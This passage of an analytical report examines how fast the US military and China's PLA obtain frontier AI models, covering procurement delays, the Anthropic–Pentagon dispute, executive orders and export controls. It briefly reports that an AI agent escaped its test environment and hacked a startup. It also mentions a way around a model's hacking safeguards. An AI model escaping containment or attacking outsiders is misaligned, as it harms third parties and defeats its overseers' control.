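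That contract was one of four that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) signed in the summer of 2025, with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each was worth up to $200 million, and the office called this a "commercial-first approach". The contracts paid for adapting the companies' models to military uses, not for giving every soldier the latest models, and each product still needed security approval.

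The Pentagon sorts cloud systems by "impact level". Level 5 is for the most sensitive unclassified data and level 6 is for secret data, and a product approved for one level needs separate approval for the next. A company can switch everyone on its public website to a new model overnight, but the military has to wait for each new model to be approved. According to the California court, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new Claude model before anyone can use it in operations. Anthropic can't update a model that is already in place, as a company would update ordinary software, and has to train a new one to replace it.

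Classified networks add another step. They have no connection to the internet, so someone must install a copy of the model on computers inside the network. Microsoft told Bloomberg in May 2024 that it had spent 18 months preparing an isolated, top-secret cloud where intelligence agencies could use OpenAI's GPT-4. The system was running by then, but the agencies still had to test and accredit it.

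Some of this time yields useful information. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI centre, told DefenseScoop that officials should have been clearer about working with the four companies to understand how they tested their models. He also wanted to know whether the companies had given the Pentagon the models' raw weights, the trained numbers that determine how a model behaves. An army could get a model sooner by skipping these checks, but it might then trust the model less.

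### How long the delay is

The table compares each model's release date with the earliest publicly known date it was available on a particular military or intelligence system. It doesn't show when a unit had trained with the model.

| Model or product | Commercial release | Government availability | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | May 2024, on a top-secret cloud awaiting accreditation | About 14 months |
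| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | November 2024, on secret systems through Palantir | About 5 months |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | April 2026, on GenAI.mil | About 8 weeks |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | August 2026, on GenAI.mil | 3 years and 9 months |

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's website for using commercial AI models on sensitive unclassified work, opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Karen Dahut, who runs Google's public sector business, gave the eight-week figure for the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro in Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google's latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026). Some Pentagon users had already tried the model in preview for several weeks, so their wait was shorter. Dahut said Google was fast because it keeps government and commercial work apart with software rather than separate data centres. She was promoting her company's product, but her explanation fits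 the short delay.

ChatGPT took much longer to reach the same website. When GenAI.mil opened, officials said that other companies' models would soon follow, and in February 2026 the Pentagon announced that ChatGPT would be one of them. In mid-June, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026) reported that the company expected to launch in early July. ChatGPT arrived on 31 August, nearly seven months after the announcement and about eight weeks later than OpenAI had estimated. It first went through "months of security testing", according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026).

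ChatGPT joined the Pentagon's generative AI portal at the same time as xAI's Grok, but it was to start with an older model. Staff would first get GPT-5.4 Terra and "soon" get GPT-5.6 Terra, OpenAI's latest, according to a person familiar with the company's work cited in DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026).

ChatGPT took almost four years to reach the Pentagon's main website for all personnel, but this delay exaggerates how far behind the military was, because the Pentagon had other ways to use similar models. By 2025, according to the CDAO, several headquarters could already use many of the latest models through an Army system. The Air Force also had its own chatbot, NIPRGPT, by then.

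The delays for individual models in the table get shorter over time. This probably reflects real progress, but the comparison is imperfect because GPT-4 went onto a top-secret cloud and Gemini 3.1 Pro onto an unclassified website. In May 2026 the Pentagon was expanding agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to put frontier models on classified networks, according to AI Brief's *Pentagon AI platform reaches 1.3M users and hundreds of thousands of agents* (2026). These agreements are only the start of the process, so they don't show how quickly the models reached users.

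### From logging in to fielding

Getting people to log in to GenAI.mil was the easy part of adopting it. Dahut said that the platform had 500,000 users within a week of opening and a million within a month. Graham (2026) reported further growth in September, to more than 2 million users in one week, out of a workforce of about 3 million with access. However, The Next Web's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* describes low adoption at launch and 1.5 million daily users six months later. These counts may disagree because officials were counting different things, such as people who had ever logged in and people who logged in on a given day.

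High user numbers are also weak evidence that people found the tools useful. Gavin Kliger, the Pentagon's chief data officer, called the growth "organic" and said the department did not tell staff how to use the models. But Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, had told them in December to make AI part of their daily work (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*). Some staff were confused when the site appeared.

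Officials' examples were mostly clerical. Someone at Navy Recruiting Command took three months, instead of several years, to build a database for managing personnel. A laboratory director at the Defense Logistics Agency cut the drafting time for descriptions of contract work from weeks to hours, which helped secure $1 million in last-minute funding. OpenAI's version was meant to help with tasks such as filling in travel forms. These savings are real, but the officials who reported them wanted to show that the platform was working. Early in 2026 the department was still "broadly unforthcoming about real-world use cases", according to DefenseScoop. One user who reviewed the site for DefenseScoop found it secure but often slow, because it needed "clunky workarounds".

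Users had also built more than 100,000 AI agents by April 2026. An agent carries out a task in several steps without a person directing each one. Agents could change a unit's work more than chatbots do, because the unit can hand over part of a process rather than ask for help with it. But users can build an agent just by describing it in ordinary language, so many of the 100,000 may have been experiments that were used only once.

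Combat units show a few signs of change. By July 2026, a GenAI.mil task force was helping the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps streamline their work, according to *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026). In an order reproduced in *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), judges wrote that the Pentagon had used Claude in connection with military operations since 2024. Some units therefore had a commercial model in serious use well before most staff had an approved chatbot. The effect on their performance is not public.

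Hegseth has argued that installing models is not enough. In January 2026 he told every service chief and regional commander to appoint someone to develop tactics alongside the new AI systems. He wanted units to rebuild their procedures as they would have designed them if current AI had existed at the time. Factories made the same kind of change when they gave each machine its own electric motor. Rebuilding procedures is likely to take much longer than eight weeks.

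### The 30-day target and NSPM-11

Hegseth's instructions were part of a strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. In it he acknowledged the problem: "The Department cannot be working off models that are months or years old." He told the CDAO to get the latest models to users within 30 days of public release, and to make this a primary criterion when buying models. Emil Michael, his under secretary for research and engineering, conceded that the department had "historically not deployed AI to its full potential", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

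The strategy listed obstacles including data sharing, security authorisations, testing, contracts and hiring. Hegseth created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that could waive any requirement not set by law, and he wanted offices to accept each other's security approvals instead of repeating them. He also accepted more risk in return for speed, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how reliably a model does what its developers and users intend.

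The Pentagon missed the 30-day target with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which took nearly twice as long. That was an early test, since Google released the model only weeks after Hegseth set the target. But when ChatGPT arrived on 31 August, almost eight months after the strategy, it still used an older model. There is no public evidence of a model reaching the whole department within 30 days, though there could be faster cases that outsiders don't know about, because the CDAO reports its deployment speeds each month to senior officials, not to the public.

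The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to review and update their buying procedures so that they could quickly bring in the most advanced models from several companies. The purpose was to close the "capability gap" between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff. Trump also ordered a training curriculum within the same 120 days. GenAI.mil had by then been open to millions of people for six months.

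There is no public confirmation that agencies met the 3 October deadline, and they could have met it by rewriting procedures without getting any model sooner. On 31 August, the public could still use a newer OpenAI model than the one on GenAI.mil. Neither target covers cases where the government gets a model before its public release.

### A small customer

The Pentagon can't easily pay AI companies enough to serve it first. Its four contracts from 2025 were together worth at most $800 million. In February 2026 Alphabet, Google's parent company, forecast capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion for the year, much of it on computing for AI. That is about $200 million, the maximum value of Google's contract, every ten hours.

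A fairer comparison would include all the Pentagon's AI spending, but there is no agreed total because AI is part of many weapons and software programmes. Even the $54.6 billion the Pentagon requested for its office for drones and other autonomous systems is less than a third of Alphabet's forecast. Most of the requested money would buy and test military systems, not train general-purpose models. Hegseth's strategy therefore relied on the "hundreds of billions" that private investors were putting into American AI.

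Companies design frontier models for their commercial customers first, and adapting them for the military is extra work for a modest payment. The modest payment also weakens the Pentagon in negotiations, because the largest AI companies, like the biotechnology and cryptography companies that Leung studied, can afford to turn down its contracts. However, the government can also threaten a company's business with other customers, as it did with Anthropic.

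### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began in autumn 2025, when they discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. Anthropic's terms already let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out cyberattacks. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its remaining restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

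Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where mistakes could be grave. He also argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He said that the military, not a company, should make military decisions, and offered to help it switch suppliers if it disliked Anthropic's terms.

The Pentagon's main argument was about command. In a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said no supplier could have a veto over the department. Michael said Anthropic had suggested that the military call the company for permission if it needed an exception to either of the two restrictions. He was also troubled that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation, which press reports in the court record identified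 as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

At the February meeting Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk" if it refused, or possibly to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct companies' production. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the label implied that Claude was too dangerous to use, while compelling its supply implied that it was essential. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

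Hegseth formalized the label on 3 March under two laws, and the Pentagon then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. But Michael was still negotiating, and on 4 March he emailed Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic challenged the two decisions in separate courts, which disagreed. On 27 August the district court in California threw out the first decision. The relevant law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic would do this, and concluded that the government had illegally punished the company for public criticism. Anthropic could not shut down, change or observe a Claude model that the military had installed, and the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model of its kind.

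On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the second decision, which rested on a 2018 law with a broader definition (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The majority read that definition as covering anyone who manipulates a product in a way that denies its use, whatever the motive. They also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law required deception or subversion, and warned that the next supplier would have to accept the government's terms or risk the same label.

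The majority answered Anthropic's point about installed models by saying that Anthropic may be unable to alter an installed copy, but it shapes the next version through training, and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". A military can protect itself from a supplier by keeping an old model, but then it falls behind. The faster it wants new models, the more it depends on the company that trains them. The 30-day target therefore increases this dependence, although contracts with several companies would reduce it.

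The exclusion remains in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse wrote that the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

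Because of the dispute, most Pentagon staff never got Claude on GenAI.mil, though anyone with a credit card could use it, and units that already had it needed a replacement. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO 'pretty confident' about life after Anthropic* reports that Michael said he was confident about the change and that the Pentagon had already deployed OpenAI's models, with Gemini to follow. Having several suppliers of similar models limited the damage, which would have been much greater if one company had been far ahead of the others. The NSA's use of Anthropic's Mythos Preview during the ban suggests that the government will make exceptions for a model it badly wants.

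NSPM-11 turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. Trump told agencies to ensure no company could disable or substantially change a military AI system without the government's approval. He also told them, as far as the law allowed, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly acted against the policy, with exceptions of up to a year. These rules protect units from losing a model during a war. They could also leave the military with fewer suppliers, and so further behind commercial AI whenever an excluded company has the best model.

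### What Chinese procurement records show

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), also rely on commercial AI. Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups were still the leading suppliers, but nearly three-quarters of the 338 organisations that won more than one contract were companies from outside the traditional defence industry, many of them young. This looks more like a crowded market than what Kliger has called "effectively a controlling relationship" between the Chinese government and its private sector, though these companies would find it much harder than Anthropic to refuse the state in public.

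The PLA can also get commercial AI through open-weight models, such as those of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. Reuters reported in October 2025 that it had seen a dozen 2025 PLA tenders that mentioned DeepSeek's models and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. A tender is a request for bids, so it shows what a unit wanted but not whether the unit received it.

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and about two months later, in March, a PLA hospital announced that it was installing a version on its own systems. Gemini 3.1 Pro took about as long to reach GenAI.mil, which serves about 3 million people rather than a single hospital. Neither case involved combat.

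Open weights remove two of the steps that slowed Claude, because a military needs neither a contract with the developer nor the developer's consent. In 2024 researchers, some of them from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, described a military chatbot they had built on an early version of Meta's Llama. Meta's terms forbade military use, but the company had no practical way to stop the researchers. The American military can use open-weight models too, and NSPM-11 encourages it to adapt them. The drawback for both countries is that the best closed models may be more capable.

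A military that downloads a model still has to secure it, connect it to useful data and train people to use it. In a 2024 study of 64 Chinese journal articles, Bresnick found that Chinese defence experts worried about poor data, weak testing and unreliable networks, which are similar to the obstacles on Hegseth's list. The procurement records don't show that the PLA overcomes these obstacles any faster. The records are also incomplete, since the PLA does not publish its most sensitive purchases, and no Chinese company has put the dates on record by suing the PLA.

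## How a government can get AI before the public

Armed forces have mostly waited for a company to release a model before starting to install it. In rising order of force, a government can instead ask a company for early access, control who else may have the model, compel the company to serve the military, or run AI development itself. American officials used the first two options in 2026 and threatened to use the third. China's government has wider powers over its companies, but its army still seems to buy most of its AI.

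### Early access by agreement

Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examine their models before release, according to the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank. Officials learned from these voluntary tests what a model could do, but the tests did not give the armed forces or intelligence agencies a model to use.

In April 2026 the NSA was on Anthropic's short list of organisations that could use its model Mythos Preview, despite the company's dispute with the Pentagon. One source said others in the department were using the model too, according to Engadget's *The NSA is reportedly using Anthropic's new model Mythos*. CISA got only a briefing on what the model could do. Axios could not establish whether turmoil at CISA, which had lost more than a third of its staff, had slowed the agency down.

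Other agencies had to ask the White House for access to Mythos, and it was still discussing terms with Anthropic in mid-April. The Energy and Treasury departments wanted to use the model to look for weaknesses in power grids and banks. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) quotes an official as saying, "All the intel agencies use Anthropic. Every agency except War wants to."

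No law entitled the NSA to Mythos Preview, so it got the model only because Anthropic agreed. Such early access depends on good relations with the company, which is probably why the NSA, a codebreaking agency, could get the model before the civilian cyber agency and most of the armed forces.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump planned to sign an order on early access to new AI models on 21 May but called it off a few hours beforehand, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The draft would have given trusted agencies and defenders of critical infrastructure up to 90 days of early access, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *America's Defenders Need an AI Fast-Lane* (2026). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, reportedly dropped his opposition when officials cut the period to 30 days, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic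 AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Trump signed the shorter version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June.

Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives the director of the NSA the main decision, which is which models count as "covered frontier models". The director makes it after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The threshold depends on a classified test of a model's hacking ability, so a model that was ordinary at hacking but exceptional at designing pathogens would fall outside the order. The director also heads Cyber Command, and so commands some of the people with the most use for covered models.

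Trump did not state what the government may do with a model once it has access, as Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out. Press coverage suggested that officials would look for weaknesses to fix. But the policy at the start of Trump's order includes cultivating "advanced AI-enabled capabilities" as well as protecting networks, which is broad enough to cover attack. Access also comes with conditions on confidentiality, security and use. A developer could presumably ask the NSA to use a model only for defence, though the Pentagon had just excluded a supplier for insisting on its own limits.

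The 30 days end when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", not to the public. Trump did not define these partners or limit how long they could have the model before the public does. Just Security notes that the government and a developer could keep a model among themselves and these partners indefinitely. That would put the military and selected companies ahead of everyone else for much longer than a month.

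Trump also disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and he invoked no particular statute. A company that declined to take part would break no law. If officials and a developer still disagreed after the 30 days, the developer could apparently go ahead with the release. The Brennan Center, however, expects fear of legal and financial retaliation to discourage this.

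The Pentagon took about eight weeks to put Gemini 3.1 Pro on an unclassified website, so even with thirty days of early access, it could field a model later than a company that started on release day. A small team of NSA specialists could start using a model much faster, because they could search for software flaws with it without connecting it to many other systems. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends giving early access to vetted teams like this and warns against mistaking a 30-day window for lasting readiness. It also wants agencies to monitor approved systems continuously instead of approving each new model from scratch.

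Every additional organisation with a copy or an account also gives thieves another target. Unauthorised users had reportedly already gained access to Mythos through a contractor's systems. The NSA's findings would need protection too, since a list of unfixed flaws in American networks would be very useful to an attacker.

### Export controls on Anthropic's models

On 12 June, ten days after Trump disclaimed any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to get a licence before letting any foreign national use its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was the public version, with safeguards against misuse for hacking. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality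 at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes Sacks's account of the government's case. A trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown officials how to get around Fable 5's safeguards. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls when it refused. Anthropic replied that the technique consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had exposed a few minor, already known weaknesses that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find.

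Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence, so outsiders have no good way to judge who was right. Hegseth made the government's security argument harder to trust by celebrating the controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic.

The department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular company now needs a licence. It had often sent such letters to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment about particular buyers in China. Using one to cut off every foreigner was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule about exports that might reach the military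 intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The military intelligence rule fits the worry about hacking, but it does not obviously justify cutting off Canadians.

The weakest point in the government's legal case is the claim that using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. The weights stay on the developer's computers, and the user sees only the model's answers. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that members thought existing law did not cover it.

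The government could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts this argument. Export rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program as an export of the source code, even though an engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it. Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible, but he wrote the day before Bloomberg published the letter, and lawyers who could read it were more sceptical.

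After two weeks, on 26 June, the department exempted "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the controls, but only for Mythos 5. It ended the controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, a week after an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued.

Export controls hold other users back, so they give the military a lead only if it already has access to the model by some other means. Anthropic's announcement made no exception for government customers, and it is not clear whether the NSA kept its access during those weeks. When Mythos 5 became available again, Anthropic described the first users as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure.

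### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6, while Anthropic's models were still off, when two White House offices asked OpenAI to start with a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Quartz (2026) gives the number of partners as 20 and reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that officials were approving access customer by customer.

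Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI agreed and described its decision as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation. But in its 26 June announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI objected to making such a process "the long-term default" because it would keep the best tools from people who needed them, including network defenders.

The administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch around 8 July, so the restriction lasted roughly two weeks. Most Pentagon staff gained nothing from it, because ChatGPT did not reach GenAI.mil until the end of August.

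The executive order set a 1 August deadline for a permanent framework. On 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The next day, representatives of more than ten companies went to the White House to review it.

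The most detailed account of that meeting is *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Officials said the framework covered only closed models, and they shared the details only with the companies present. No single department was in charge. Five Democratic senators had written beforehand to ask what standards officials used and why they had restricted Anthropic. Excluding open-weight models leaves a large gap, because once a developer has published a model's weights, a government can't get access before the public by asking for a preview.

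The White House had still not published the framework as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In early November, The Information (2026) reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

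### Whether this amounts to licensing

Under an ordinary licensing system, a company may not sell something until an official permits it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the government has built the equivalent for AI without a law. It says that no single step amounts to licensing, but that officials now set secret standards, help choose who gets a model early and decide when the public can have it. After the government forced Anthropic's best models off the market, no company could treat a government request as optional.

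The criticism comes from the right as well as from Trump's opponents. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, calls the result a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

The government responds that the arrangement is voluntary. Trump ruled out mandatory licensing in the order, and Sacks described the action against Anthropic as a last resort, saying the company had put its product ahead of safety. On 30 September, six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed White House commitments on independent audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, interprets this as a decision to stick with self-regulation.

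The critics have the stronger argument about June, when OpenAI received its request less than two weeks after the government had made an example of its main competitor. But "licensing" makes the arrangement sound more settled than it is. Companies in a licensed industry usually know the rules and can appeal a refusal, whereas AI companies had an unpublished framework and no single agency to apply to. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, makes the more modest claim that the classified test provides a basis for a mandatory system, even though Trump disclaimed one.

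The terms, which are still secret, matter more to the military than the label because they determine whether the NSA gets each new model and how the agency may use it.

### Compelling a company

The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950, allows the president to make companies accept contracts for national defence and fill them ahead of other orders. Using it for AI would give the armed forces access to a model, or the computing power to run it, before other customers. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the law against Anthropic, so no court had to decide how far the law extends.

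The law works best for standard goods. The Commerce Department's rules generally let a company reject a priority order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it doesn't supply. Anthropic could have argued that its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons were regular terms, and that it didn't supply a version of Claude without them. The government could have replied that Anthropic already made special models for national security users. The department can also override these grounds for refusal, though that might only have moved the dispute to the courts.

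Even if the government had won in court, it would still have needed the developer's willing cooperation. Steel from a reluctant factory is just as strong, but a military that uses AI needs the developer to train new models, fix failures and help adapt the product to its work, and reluctant engineers could do this badly without openly refusing. A government can therefore use compulsion more effectively to secure an existing model than to keep its military ahead.

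The law also allows the government to demand information. President Biden used it in an October 2023 executive order to make developers report on their largest training runs and share the results of safety tests. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

### Proposals for a state-run project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI first. The commission mainly proposed long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, with top priority for their supplies under the Defense Production Act. It did not propose taking the companies over. The government's role would be more like its role in buying early computer chips than its role in building the atomic bomb.

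Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected something much closer to the original Manhattan Project. In Situational Awareness (2024), he forecast that between late 2026 and 2028 the government would take charge, a few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site, and a trillion-dollar computing cluster would be built at record speed. He argued that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that poor security at American companies made it trivial for China to steal their methods. No such project is publicly known as of early December 2026, but the period he named has only just begun.

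The US government would need a new law to take over an AI company. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorised it. The government would also have to compensate the owners. A takeover would cost far more than the Manhattan Project, since Alphabet's capital spending for 2026 alone is about five times what that project cost in today's money.

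Critics of Aschenbrenner's forecast compare AI to electricity. Every tank and missile depends on electricity, yet no government had to run a secret project to develop it. Armed forces bought electrical goods from an open industry and kept secret only the last few steps in making a weapon. Jet engines and computers followed the same pattern, and the atomic bomb was a rare exception. If general AI models are like electricity, the Pentagon can buy them from companies and protect the military data and software it adds.

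Others reply that electricity had no bottleneck comparable to advanced chips. Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of them, and a government can watch or restrict a few huge data centres much as it can watch uranium enrichment plants. They also argue that the secret worth protecting is the model itself, because the software that turns it into a useful agent is cheap by comparison, and a rival that stole the weights could quickly build its own.

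The disagreement is about how much work it takes to turn a general model into a military result. Mythos Preview is evidence that it can take little, since the same model that a company might use to write software could also find and exploit flaws in software. The chip bottleneck is good evidence that a government could control frontier AI, but not that it would need to own it. American officials restricted who could use Mythos-class models but left the companies in private hands.

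A government takeover could also come too late. If very capable AI arrived before officials understood its importance, the chips and methods might already be too widespread to control. The government would have a better chance if AI could do many ordinary jobs before it could do AI research.

Even a well-timed project could leak. Harris and Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, spent a year interviewing more than 100 people in AI, intelligence and data centre construction. They write in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) that key parts for American data centres come from China, that companies in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips, and that replacing these suppliers would take years. They also point out that a large fraction of the researchers at American AI companies are Chinese nationals. Excluding them would slow the work, but Chinese intelligence could put pressure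 on those who were included.

They also suggest, more surprisingly, that China's government might benefit from an American company's discovery before the Pentagon does. American agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies, but Chinese agencies face no such restriction. Many of the interviews are anonymous, and the claim that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading laboratory is impossible to check. Still, the legal difference is real, so a company can find it easier to keep secrets from its own government than from a foreign one.

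### Military-civil fusion in China

Xi Jinping made military-civil fusion a national strategy in 2015 and two years later took charge of a new commission to direct it. The aim is for the armed forces and the civilian economy to share technology, people and facilities so that both benefit. The idea predates Xi's leadership, but he made it a much higher political priority.

Chinese law gives the state a strong claim on companies. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, and a 2010 law on defence mobilisation lets the state requisition civilian property in an emergency. A Chinese AI company that sued the government would be taking a much bigger risk than Anthropic did. Since August 2023, companies have also had to register many public chatbots and pass a security assessment before launch. China therefore had an openly mandatory form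 of approval before the United States had a disputed one, although the Chinese regulator is civilian and has concentrated on political content.

In practice, procurement records show that China's army still often acts like a customer. Private companies need security clearances to bid for sensitive work, and state-owned defence groups have reasons to protect their share. Chinese officials have used the phrase "military-civil fusion" less in public since around 2020, when American sanctions had made it a liability for companies. This doesn't show that they dropped the policy.

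There is no public evidence of the PLA using a Chinese frontier model before its release. Secret access would be easy to arrange and hard for outsiders to detect. But when a company such as DeepSeek publishes a model's weights, the PLA loses most of any head start it had, because foreign militaries can download it too.

Export controls could change this. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. In June, American officials had claimed the power to control that kind of access. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and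 new open-source exports would go through a simpler licensing process.

Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. The controls would let Beijing keep an especially powerful model in China, but they would not by themselves get it to the PLA any sooner.

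### Models that stay inside the company

Whichever option a government chooses, the developer has usually used the model first, as Anthropic's staff did with Mythos Preview. Under Executive Order 14409, a developer may ask whether a model still "under development" qualifies for early government access, but it doesn't have to. The 30-day period also depends on a planned release, so it would never begin if a company kept a model for its own research.

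The June export controls did apply within Anthropic, because they covered its foreign employees, but the company had already announced both models by then. Officials can't restrict, requisition or nationalise a model they don't know exists, and they lost their main source of compulsory reports when Trump revoked Biden's order. In or before early 2025, a former researcher told Harris and Harris that "the government doesn’t really know what’s going on in the labs." Officials have had more contact with the companies since then, but mostly when the companies chose to talk.

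Models can also affect outsiders while they are still in testing. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked a technology startup, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). A Democrat and a Republican in Congress responded with a bill for an AI "kill switch". LawAI, a legal research group, wants mandatory reports of such incidents and wants the government to see more of how companies use models internally.

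More visibility into AI companies' work would shorten the government's delay in getting new models but might not remove it. A company's researchers can use a new model as soon as it is good enough to help them, possibly months before it is ready for anyone else. If they use it to develop the next model, the company could stay a full generation ahead of the NSA even if it shares every model with the agency 30 days before release.

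## How long a lead lasts and what it is worth

A military lead depends on how soon each side gets access to a model and how long each takes to field it. Thirty days of early access will not put an army ahead if it then needs six months to field the model and its rival needs far less.

### Calculating a lead

The arithmetic is simple:

Lead = (rival's access date + rival's fielding time) − (own access date + own fielding time)

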